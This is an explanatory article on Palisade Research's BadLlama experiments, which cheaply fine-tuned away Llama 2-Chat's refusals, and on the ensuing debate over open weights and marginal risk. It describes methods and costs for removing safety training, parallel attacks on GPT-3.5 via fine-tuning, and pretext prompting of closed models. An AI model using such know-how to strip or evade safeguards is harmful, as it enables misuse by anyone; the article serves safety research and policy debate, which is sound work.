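# Palisade Research on releasing AI model weights, and the debate with open-source advocates

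## Open weights, safety fine-tuning and Meta's Llama releases up to July 2023

A company that has trained a large language model can keep it on its own computers and let the public use it over the internet, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or it can publish the model itself as a file to download. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a family of models named Llama 2 for download in July 2023. Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, then showed that for less than $200 it could undo the training that made Llama 2 refuse harmful requests, and argued against publishing powerful models. Supporters of open models replied that a model that answers harmful questions does not necessarily enable more harm than search engines and other models already do.

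### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

The file that Meta published holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The "70B" in the name of the largest Llama 2 model stands for 70 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model is available only through the developer's service.

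In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them. Pretraining is the expensive stage. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers described the models, reports pretraining on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 3.3 million hours of processor time for the whole family.

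Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of an engineer who wants song lyrics in the style of Stephen Sondheim and so trains a general-purpose model further on the lyrics of Sondheim's musicals alone. Developers make chat models the same way, using examples of questions and good answers. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta collected 27,540 such examples, and then more than a million human judgments of which of two answers was better.

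Safety fine-tuning uses the same technique to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In an example from Touvron and colleagues, an early version of Llama 2-Chat was asked for a scam email requesting $10,000 and wrote it. A later version, after safety training, declined and offered to help with something legitimate. On ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text, the rate was 24.6% for the 70B base model and 0.01% for the 70B chat model.

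Fine-tuning's effect on the underlying ability is less clear. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told Filan in the podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that safety fine-tuning is "not unlearning". In his account, the base model has learned from many examples of bad behaviour on the internet, and safety fine-tuning mostly trains it not to show that behaviour. Ladish admitted that he had no good mechanistic understanding of why. Meta's data choices are consistent with his account. Meta did not filter toxic material out of the pretraining text, partly to make the base models more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and partly because less filtered models needed fewer fine-tuning examples to become acceptably safe. The chat model's good behaviour therefore relied heavily on fine-tuning.

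### Two controls on misuse

*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), the first of Palisade's papers on Llama 2, divides a developer's defences against misuse into two kinds. One is moderation and filtering at the developer's own service. Every request to a closed model passes through the company's machines, so the company can screen both the request and the reply, using anything from a list of forbidden keywords to a second language model that checks the exchange. The news site The Decoder gave the example of OpenAI, which could set filters against violent or sexual content because people could reach GPT-3 and ChatGPT only through its interfaces. Hosting the model also gives a company some control over retraining. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models, as Nobel and colleagues note, but on its own servers and with restrictions on the material they may use.

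The other defence is safety fine-tuning, which sits in the weights.

Publishing the weights removes the first defence, because when people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't screen what they send or receive. Meta supplied sample code for checking inputs and outputs alongside Llama 2, but users can leave it out. Safety fine-tuning is part of the downloaded weights, so it matters a great deal whether users can undo it with further fine-tuning.

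Meta also set legal terms, including an acceptable use policy, and wrote a *Responsible Use Guide* for people building products on Llama 2. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank broadly sympathetic to open models, observed that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers". Such rules and guides help people who mean to behave well but do little to stop anyone else. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) points out that nobody can recall weights after publishing them, so a developer who discovers serious misuse cannot undo the release.

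### The Llama 1 leak and the release of Llama 2

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, offered the first Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial licence. Meta would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. It gave preventing misuse as a reason for the restriction.

Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), and copies spread. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It appeared to be filing takedown requests against copies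 it found online.

The leak intensified an existing argument over open release. Critics expected bad actors to take advantage, while Fortune (2023) reported that some advocates of open research thought the leak would push developers to establish safeguards. Ladish, one of the critics, predicted floods of personalised spam and phishing and wrote that "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea." Ladish later told Filan that the leak had been predictable, since a file that thousands of researchers hold will probably get out. Meta counted more than 100,000 requests for access to Llama 1, which lends this view some support.

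On 18 July, Meta (2023) announced the next generation, Llama 2, which was free for research and most commercial use. Anyone who accepted the terms could now get the models, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta argued that this would let businesses and researchers build on a model they could never afford to train themselves. It also argued that access would improve safety because outside developers could "stress test them, identifying and solving problems fast, as a community".

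Lermen and colleagues describe Llama 2 70B as the most capable open-weight model at the time, but it was some way behind the best closed models. Touvron and colleagues report that it scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

Meta published the Llama 2 base models on the same day as the chat models. The base models had been through no safety fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues warn that people should deploy them "only after significant safety tuning", but nothing in the files enforces the warning. Anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without trained-in refusals could therefore have one from the first day, but it would have lacked the chat training, with its million-odd human judgments, that makes a model pleasant and useful to talk to. An attacker who starts from the chat model keeps the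 benefit of that training and has only the refusals to remove. The size of this advantage is part of the later dispute.

Meta probably wanted its safety training to give ordinary users a chat model that behaved well as delivered, and was content for technical users to alter it. If it had been trying to keep a harmful version of Llama 2 out of everyone's hands, it would hardly have published the base models too. Meta took its aim seriously enough to delay a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had enough time to test that model.

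### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Touvron and colleagues describe three steps. The first was supervised safety fine-tuning. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought might draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe and helpful answer the model should give. Meta's instructions covered three groups of risk: criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice, for instance on medicine or law. They also listed ways of disguising a request, such as role play, false premises, deliberate misspelling and languages other than English. The model learned quickly from these demonstrations, and Meta moved on to the next step after a few thousand.

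The second step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators again wrote risky prompts, but now they compared several of the model's own answers and chose the safest. Meta used these choices to train a reward model that scored answers for safety, then adjusted the chat model towards answers with high scores. A second reward model scored helpfulness. Meta kept the two apart because the goals can conflict. For example, an answer with detailed instructions for building a bomb is helpful but unsafe.

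The third step, safety context distillation, builds on the fact that a model tends to give safer answers when a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" precedes the request. Meta generated answers with such a sentence included, then fine-tuned the model to give the same answers without it. The technique sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

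Meta also ran several months of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. (Gade and colleagues write that Meta hired over 350 people for the first training step alone, but Meta's own paper gives that figure for the red teams.) Meta used their findings in further training. For the 7B model, the number of successful attack prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The teams also checked whether the models could help anyone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings on these weapons "marginal" and say that Meta mitigated them.

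In a final evaluation, human raters judged answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety guidelines about as often as the other models tested, including ChatGPT, or less often. Touvron and colleagues concede that using Meta's own guidelines probably tilted the result in Llama's favour. The more safety data Meta used in training, the more often the model refused innocent requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

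By the standards of 2023 this was a serious effort, and Ladish told Filan that Meta had done "a pretty decent job". But all the attacks Touvron and colleagues describe are ways of wording a prompt. Lermen and colleagues note that the paper does not discuss an attacker who retrains the model, even though anyone could do this once Meta released the weights.

### "Open source" and "open weights"

Meta called Llama 2 "open source", which drew immediate objections. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term for software, responded with *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Under its definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of use, but Llama 2's licence did. The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) reported that nobody could use the model to train other language models, and that any service with more than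 700 million monthly users needed special permission from Meta. The Initiative welcomed the wider access but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

Meta could have resolved that complaint by rewriting its licence, but not the one raised by Simon Lermen, who worked on both of Palisade's Llama 2 papers. He argued that people can read an open-source program's code, find bugs, explain its behaviour and submit corrections, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read. Lermen thought that advocates of open models used the term "open source" to benefit from the good reputation of open-source software, including in arguments about regulation.

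Lermen slightly overstated the point by adding that people cannot change weights either. People often change them, and Palisade's own experiments depended on how easy this is. But outsiders cannot look through the weights, find the cause of a fault and submit a fix for everyone. Nobel and colleagues develop this side of the argument. Meta did not publish Llama's training data, so outsiders could adjust the finished model but could not rebuild it differently. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative adopted a definition of open-source AI that requires detailed information about the training data as well as the code and the weights. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Llama, like most models marketed as open source, did not meet it.

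The dispute over the name matters to Meta's safety argument, which relies on the experience of open-source software, where many people read the code and find bugs. Nobel and colleagues accept that this partly applies to open-weight models, since outsiders can test them far more freely than closed ones and publish what they find. But outsiders often cannot trace a fault to its cause. Even when Meta corrects a fault in a new release, the old weights stay in circulation, and anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep using it.

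### Palisade Research and the summer of 2023

An early job advertisement for Palisade Research lists a staff of three and gives the organisation's purpose as making "concrete demonstrations of dangerous capabilities" to inform policymakers and the public. Ladish, who led it, had earlier helped build the information security programme at the AI company Anthropic. The Llama work started in the summer of 2023 at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones, where Ladish was mentoring and Lermen and Pranav Gade were fellows. Ladish told Filan that they wanted to know whether someone could cheaply reverse safety fine-tuning while keeping a model's ability to follow instructions. Most people assumed so, but as far as Ladish knew, nobody had tested it. They could not use Llama 1 itself, because Meta had released only base models, which had no safety training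 to reverse. They began instead with Alpaca, a version of Llama 1 that a Stanford team had fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse some harmful ones. A few weeks later Meta released Llama 2-Chat, which had far more safety training, and they switched to that.

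## The 2023 BadLlama experiments and the case Palisade built on them

Gade first tried to push Alpaca back towards the behaviour of a base model. This cost only about $50, but the outcome depended heavily on the settings he chose, and the altered model often repeated itself. In *unRLHF*, a forum post dated 12 October, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) write that they had expected Meta to release only the chat versions of Llama 2 and were "quite surprised" when it published the base models as well. There was little point in recreating a base model when anyone could download one, and base models were not very helpful anyway, so Gade instead started from a chat model and tried to remove its refusals while keeping the rest of its training. This worked and cost about $160. The team named the result BadLlama and later used the name for all its altered Llama models. A second post, on the 70B model,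 appeared at about the same time, and papers on both models soon followed.

### The 13B model

Gade and colleagues first checked whether the altered model, BadLlama, still refused harmful requests. They compared it with Llama 2-Chat 13B and WizardLM-uncensored on AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful instructions. WizardLM-uncensored was a Llama 2 model that another developer had trained not to refuse requests and had published, and it ranked highest among such models of its size. Llama 2-Chat refused 99.03% of the requests, WizardLM-uncensored 13.26% and BadLlama 2.11%. With up to three tries at each request, BadLlama's refusals fell to zero, while Llama 2-Chat still refused 98.65%.

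The researchers thought AdvBench was a weak test because it included 24 slight variations on a question about building a bomb and neglected large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. They had also counted refusals crudely, by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I am sorry". So they built a new test, RefusalBench, with seven categories: weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illegal activity and misinformation. They wrote some requests for each category and had GPT-4 produce about ten variations on each, which gave 783 in all. RefusalBench shares some of AdvBench's repetitiveness, since its requests derive from only about eighty originals.

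The judging was more careful this time. Three contractors read the answers in random order, without knowing which model had produced them, and decided whether each was a refusal. They disagreed in 3% of cases, and the researchers settled those themselves. BadLlama followed 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60 to 80%, depending on the category, and Llama 2-Chat followed almost none.

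A model can also respond without refusing and still be unhelpful, for instance by answering a milder question, so the researchers had one person rate every answer as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. BadLlama's answers averaged between moderately and very helpful, and WizardLM-uncensored's averaged about moderately helpful. These scores are much weaker evidence than the refusal counts, because no second rater checked them and reading a set of instructions doesn't show whether they work.

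The study also measured only whether BadLlama would answer. It did not compare people working with the model against people working without it, so it did not measure uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with the model's help. Ladish acknowledged the difference when he talked to Filan in 2024, saying that BadLlama would answer any question but was "just not that smart", and so was not much help for many purposes.

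To check whether they had damaged the model, the researchers also ran BadLlama on eight common benchmarks of general ability. It did slightly worse than Llama 2-Chat on most and slightly better on one.

### The 70B model

Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, using a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers that modify their effect. The researchers used a single rented graphics processor (GPU) and spent less than $200, including the rent. One engineer did most of the work.

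The altered model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench requests. On RefusalBench it refused 3 of 783, against 618 for the original Llama 2-Chat 70B. A phrase search produced both RefusalBench counts, and a person who read all 783 of the altered model's answers found 4 refusals. The altered model's general ability was again close to the original's. It scored 63% on MMLU, an academic exam, against 62% for the original, and 83% against 82% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

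The count of 618 refusals was probably too low, since it would mean that Llama 2-Chat 70B complied with about a fifth of the harmful requests, whereas Gade's contractors found that the 13B model refused nearly everything. In a revised version of the paper, Lermen and colleagues changed the count to 744 refusals for the original model and 5 for the altered one, which widened the gap between them. They gave no reason for the change, but a phrase search can easily miss refusals that are worded unexpectedly.

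Lermen and colleagues presented the revised paper at a 2024 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. It also added 103 requests to violate copyright, which the training examples had not covered. The altered model refused 1.9% of all the requests, copyright included, which implies that it refused about a dozen of the copyright requests and followed the rest. So the fine-tuning had weakened refusal in general, although it worked best on the kinds of request the examples covered.

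The forum post on this work, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, informally compares the altered 7B and 70B models. Given the same request for a catastrophic plan, the 70B model gave a coherent answer, while the 7B model listed ten steps, the second of which was to develop a plan. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the researchers' general impression that the larger models gave better answers. Removing refusals gives users access to whatever abilities the model already has, and those are limited in a weak model.

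### What the cost figures compare

Gade and colleagues compared the cost of making BadLlama with the cost of pretraining the model it was based on. Meta had reported that pretraining the 13B model took 368,640 GPU hours, which would cost $552,960 at $1.50 an hour. Altering the model cost less than $200 at the same rate, so pretraining cost more than 2,700 times as much.

This shows how much a developer gives away by publishing weights. Someone who could never afford to train a model like Llama 2 can have one without refusals for under $200, though that sum excludes labour, and Gade spent a summer finding a method that worked. The $552,960 covers only pretraining, so the comparison does not show that removing safety training is cheaper than adding it. Safety training, like its removal, is done by fine-tuning and needs far less computing than pretraining. Much of its cost probably goes to annotators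 and red teamers. Removing it very likely still cost far less than adding it, but neither paper gives a figure for safety training to compare with the $200.

The experiments were notable mainly for their low cost. Ladish told Filan that he had been fairly sure the team could reverse the training, but had not known whether it would be expensive. *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, says its writer had expected it to take a few months of research. Palisade's repeat on Llama 3, *Badllama 3* (2024), lowered the cost further.

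### Two other teams, and what Palisade withheld

Filan counted at least three papers in October 2023 that did basically the same thing. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered eight chat models from five organisations. The models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test requests before the change and to at least 98% afterwards, with little loss of general ability.

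*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar outcome for the 7B Llama 2 chat model and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. The researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. On a test of 330 harmful requests, the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating rose from 1.8% to as much as 91.8%. Fine-tuning the model on an ordinary set of harmless instructions also unintentionally raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8%.

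This last result complicates the case against open weights. If a customer can remove a closed model's safety training through its maker's own website, keeping the weights secret is less of a protection than it seems, and Qi and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the company that runs the service can add safeguards. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and they found that mixing refusal examples into the customer's training data cut the rate of the most harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. OpenAI could require this for every customer, whereas Meta cannot impose anything on people who already have Llama 2.

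The parallel papers also matter because nobody could fully check Palisade's own work. The team did not publish the altered weights, the training data or the exact method. Lermen and colleagues described two risks, that somebody might misuse the altered model and that somebody might copy the procedure and misuse the result. They judged the first risk to be low, partly because other developers had already released Llama 2 models without refusals. On the second, they thought that giving the basic idea, the cost and the results was enough to make the point convincingly, though they accepted that they might inspire imitators.

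One forum commenter, who had privately found the same weakness, objected to even this much disclosure, thinking it wrong to publicise a problem without offering a solution. Lermen replied that somebody had to show clearly that current safety training did not withstand fine-tuning. By the time Ladish spoke to Filan, so many people had published their own methods that secrecy no longer mattered much, and Ladish was willing to outline the approach.

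### The argument

Palisade's case against releasing powerful models rests on four claims:

1. Safety fine-tuning hides a model's harmful abilities but does not delete them.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the safety fine-tuning cheaply.
3. Nobody can recall published weights, so the safeguards in an open-weight model must withstand all future methods of removing them.
4. Later models will be able to do far more harm than Llama 2.

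The experiments directly test the claim that safety training can be removed cheaply, and they settle it for 2023 models. Three teams working separately on models from several developers got nearly the same result.

They also give good evidence that the abilities were hidden all along. In their forum post, Gade and colleagues compare refusal training to a fence with the model's abilities still behind it. The comparison would be a poor one if the fine-tuning had taught the model harmful content. But Yang and colleagues tested their altered models only on categories of request that they had kept out of the training examples, and the models complied almost every time. Lermen's copyright requests support the same conclusion. So little training is unlikely to have supplied the answers. They most likely came from pretraining, so they can be no better than what the model learned there.

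Published weights cannot be recalled, as was clear without any experiment. Palisade points out that the developer of a closed model can respond to a new way around its safeguards by changing the model or the filters, but an open-weight model has to withstand every technique invented after its release. This is a severe standard, and the revised 70B paper offers little hope of meeting it. Lermen and colleagues knew of no technique that provably removes dangerous abilities from a model without damaging it. They thought that filtering the pretraining text would help somewhat, but not where the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. How much irreversibility matters depends on how dangerous the model is, because a model that cannot do serious harm does not need safeguards that last forever.

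The experiments did not answer that question. The researchers relied on forecasts, mainly the testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the US Senate in July 2023. Amodei said that a straightforward extrapolation over two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. The two papers also differ somewhat on the risks from models that already existed. Gade and colleagues wrote that Llama 2 was probably already capable of misuse "at scale", chiefly for deception, harassment and disinformation, though they did not know how severe the harm would be. In the revised 70B paper, Lermen and colleagues called the scope of misuse risks from current models "limited".

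Gade and colleagues only removed refusals. They also raised the possibility, which they did not test, that an attacker could train a model to be better at something harmful, such as deception. If that works well, an altered model could be more dangerous than the BadLlama experiments would reveal.

### The objection from the base models

Charles Foster, a commenter on the first forum post, thought the demonstration was unfair to Meta. He argued that Meta had also knowingly published base models without safety training, so it was evidently not trying to stop technical users from altering Llama 2. In his view, the researchers had faulted the safety training for failing against a kind of attack it was never meant to resist. He would have preferred them to argue openly that Meta should defend against such attacks.

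Gade replied that Meta's delay of the 34B model showed that safety was one of its main concerns. Foster answered that Meta would also have held the model back if it only wanted chat models that behaved well as delivered. Gade said this made sense. He wanted people, especially those without a technical background, to understand the difference between a model that behaves safely as delivered and one that stays safe no matter who has it. He also thought developers should know how cheaply safety fine-tuning could be removed when deciding what to release.

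He also argued that a model built from the chat version is better than one built from the base version. The 13B study offers some support. WizardLM-uncensored, which its developer had trained from a base model, refused more often than BadLlama and scored lower on helpfulness. But the two models also differed in their training examples, and WizardLM-uncensored still answered most harmful requests, and an attacker could simply download it.

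Foster was right about Meta's aims, but his objection weakens the argument about releases much less, and in one respect it supports Palisade. If Meta was also giving away models without safety training, the safety training in the chat models was never protecting the public from determined misuse, so it is not a reason to think a release is safe.

### Assessing releases or restricting them

The researchers make modest requests in the papers. Lermen and colleagues "strongly recommend that AI developers evaluate risks from fine-tuning" before they decide to release weights, and Gade and colleagues ask for more comprehensive risk assessments. Gade's forum post suggests removing a model's refusals first and then testing what it can do. Otherwise a tester cannot easily tell a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that declines to share it. Later researchers have built tools for this. *A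 Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, for example, describes software that strips a model's safeguards and then measures its knowledge separately from its compliance. Many supporters of open models could accept these recommendations.

The forum posts go much further. Gade and colleagues present their result as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights". The post on the 70B model argues that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution." It asks Meta to reconsider its policy of releasing powerful models, and complains that the company had published state-of-the-art models without any visible analysis of the risks.

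The researchers granted that open release helps other developers, as Meta had stressed, and makes some kinds of safety research possible. But they argued that it also makes safety research less useful, since some of the people who download a model will not apply the safety measures the research produces. They expected future releases to do more harm than good. That judgement may be right, but the experiments did not measure the size of the harms or benefits. Yang and colleagues had much the same evidence but wrote that they "advocate open-sourcing LLMs" and called for better safeguards.

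The 70B post ends by arguing that, if fine-tuning can remove safety controls, releasing the weights of a model "capable of defeating all of us combined" would almost guarantee an existential catastrophe. Ladish gave Filan one reason someone might remove the controls from such a model. He said safeguards probably make a system slower or less capable, so a group that is behind in a race and using a model it has taken from someone else would be tempted to remove them.

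Few people would defend publishing a model that could defeat humanity, so the claim is easy to accept. But Llama 2 was nowhere near that capable, and the post does not specify what level of capability between the two should lead a developer to stop releasing weights.

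## The marginal-risk objection and Palisade's replies, from 2023 on

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the main objection to Palisade's argument a month before Palisade published its results. On 13 September 2023 he attended a closed meeting on AI at the US Senate with more than two-thirds of the senators. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said there that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people familiar with the meeting cited by the Washington Post.

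It is unclear whether Harris was describing Palisade's work. Ladish later told Filan that Harris "mentioned the work", meaning BadLlama, at the meeting. But the press report credits Harris's own team and doesn't name Palisade, and $800 is more than four times what Palisade said it had spent. Palisade was in touch with Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, by November 2023, when Ladish was a guest on its podcast episode *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI*. The episode's notes recommend the 13B paper.

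Accounts also differ on how the audience received the exchange. Benzinga reported six months later, in *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, that the audience burst out laughing at Harris. About a week after the meeting, a senator who was present said the exchange was one of the few moments that caught people's attention.

A commenter on an online forum thought Harris's claim was almost certainly wrong on one of two counts. If accurate instructions are all over the internet, Llama 2 may have learned them, but anyone can also find them with a search engine. If they are hard to find, Llama 2 probably never learned them, since Amodei had told Congress that even Anthropic's much better models could not reliably give such instructions. Another commenter replied that a model saves its user the work of piecing together fragments from different places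 and deciding which to trust. That is a real advantage, but measuring it would take an experiment, and neither Harris nor Zuckerberg offered one.

### A test for added risk

*Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), put the objection more carefully. It focused on marginal risk, which is how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or older technology such as search engines.

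Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea into a method. They accept most of what BadLlama was meant to demonstrate, including that users can fine-tune away an open model's safeguards, but argue that this is not enough to show that releasing a model makes the world more dangerous. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta, Hugging Face (which hosts them for download) and Mozilla AI, though most were at universities or nonprofits.

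Their method has six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. A criminal might, for example, use BadLlama for spear phishing, which means sending scam emails tailored to each victim.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who the attacker is, what resources he has and how he would use the model. Here he is a criminal with little skill who leaves the writing to BadLlama.
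2. **Describe the risk that exists without open models.** Criminals already send such emails. Ladish, whose team was building phishing tools to demonstrate the danger, told Filan that "you could hire someone to do all those things", and that automation mainly saved time and money.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Email services filter out suspicious messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Ladish once dealt with a fraudulent landlord who wanted to move the conversation from email to text messages, apparently because Gmail flags senders who phish many people and text messaging does not.
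4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst compares BadLlama with what the criminal could use instead. Palisade's refusal counts don't include this comparison, and Ladish's own experience suggests that the difference is small. He said that ChatGPT, a closed service, would look up a person online and write the email as long as the user did not call it phishing.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Ladish expected people to stop judging emails by whether the text looked plausible and to rely on verifying the sender.
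6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** An important one in this case is whether writing the emails was ever what held criminals back.

On this analysis, BadLlama adds little to phishing beyond what ChatGPT already offered. Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing. They found the threat clearly described, but no analysis of whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. A reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by two of the paper's authors, asked why a large increase in the scale of phishing did not count as marginal risk. The reply was that Hazell had shown only that models help write the content. But the reader had a point, because if each attempt becomes much cheaper, criminals will probably make more attempts, and more will succeed even if filters catch the same proportion.

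Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete, though they stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. The seventh, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, showed a marginal risk that existing defences did not adequately address. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image generators let people without skill produce them, and users could adapt a generator to depict a particular person. Developers of closed generators could enforce rules against such images, but users of open generators easily got round those rules.

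So the test does not always support open release. The case of sexual images involves image generators rather than language models, but it looks much like the one Palisade feared, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

Many of the same researchers then wrote to the US Commerce Department, which was consulting on open-weight models in March 2024. In their letter, published by Stanford HAI (2024), they argue that the evidence was too limited for a decisive recommendation and that "substantive requirements for foundation model developers should be based on substantial empirical evidence". They suggest that it may be best to intervene downstream of the models, for example on the platforms where people distribute abusive images.

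The letter puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable for harms that appear gradually and can still be limited once they appear. Palisade was worried about a model whose dangers become clear only after release, when it is too late to withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their framework does not cover unforeseen risks and cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

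### Ladish's reply

Ladish responded to the objection in his April 2024 interview with Filan, who said he had some sympathy with critics who ask "Can I Google it?" Ladish called the Kapoor paper "great" and accepted its test. If something takes five seconds to find on Google and two seconds to get from Llama, he said, there is basically no difference. He said evaluators should look for harms that are impossible, or much harder, without the model. Palisade planned to do this for hacking by comparing how well people solved security puzzles with and without AI help, and how well AI systems solved them alone.

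Ladish thought biological weapons were a difficult case to judge. He had worked on biosecurity policy at Stanford, and believed bioterrorism was prevented mainly by a shortage of capable people who wanted to kill on a large scale. He thought a language model combined with other tools might increase the number of capable people tenfold, which "might be a big deal", but very few of them would have the motive.

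The risk from cyberattacks was clearer. Criminals already make money by encrypting people's files and selling back access, so they have a clear motive to use AI. Hacking also depends almost entirely on knowledge, and an attacker can test ideas quickly and cheaply. Ladish was confident that AI would help attackers but did not know how much.

Ladish partly disagreed with Kapoor's group about automated vulnerability-finding. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the risk from it to be low because defenders can use the same tools, assuming that defenders would keep better access to them and invest in using them. Ladish agreed that AI would help defenders a great deal. But as a security engineer he had scanned thousands of computers for known flaws, and had seen that somebody still had to install each repair and deal with whatever it broke. He expected Google and Apple to keep up with attackers and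 many makers of internet-connected household devices to fall behind. This disagreement is about how fast organisations repair their systems, which the BadLlama experiments did not test.

Ladish's main complaint was that the Kapoor paper did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He argued that if companies keep releasing more powerful weights, someone might eventually build AGI on top of them, or learn how to build it by studying them. He called this "the most important part" of the question. It is also central to his organisation, Palisade Research, which describes its mission as helping people avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". A footnote in the paper mentions "speculative AI takeover scenarios" and sets them aside, but the paper doesn't discuss whether open weights could bring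 AGI closer.

Ladish answered Zuckerberg in a similar way: "Yep, that's true, but can we talk about future systems?" He thought people focused too much on what current models could do. He wanted governments to bring leading researchers together to agree on red lines, meaning levels of capability beyond which developers would have to work differently. He would have included Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher he said he disliked. One of his examples of going too far was an AI system that could build a successor more than twice as good without human help. He thought developers had already reached the point where governments should require them to change.

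This is a limited defence of BadLlama, because Ladish conceded that the right question was what a model adds and agreed with Zuckerberg about Llama 2. His point about future systems does answer the objection, though it rests on a forecast. Marginal risk changes as models improve, as Kapoor and colleagues themselves say.

The point about AGI changes the subject, but legitimately, since anyone deciding whether to release a model should consider all the harm it might do. The marginal-risk test also applies to AGI, where it would measure how much sooner someone could build it with the released weights than without them. Ladish saw the difficulty and said that one would have to explain why the leading laboratories had not built AGI first. The refusal experiments add very little to this part of the case, because someone can usually learn from a model's design or build on its abilities whether or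 not it refuses to write a scam email.

### Disguised requests to closed models

Kapoor and colleagues also wanted comparisons with closed models, an issue a commenter had already raised on Palisade's forum post about the 70B model. The commenter agreed that releasing weights was reckless but wondered whether a fine-tuned open model was much more useful to a criminal than the ordinary public version of GPT-3.5. The commenter's reasoning was that somebody who wanted help with ransomware could invent an innocent reason for asking. The commenter distinguished this from jailbreaks, which add specially constructed text to a prompt to make the model ignore its training.

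Lermen asked whether the commenter had tried using innocent pretexts for requests such as a threat of mass violence or a biological weapon. He suspected that this would take a very long time or be nearly impossible. He thought pretexts worked because models were "kind of dumb", and that later models would probably recognize them. He predicted that closed chat services could become really secure against manipulation by prompts, but that open models probably never would, because anyone could make them unsafe again with brief fine-tuning.

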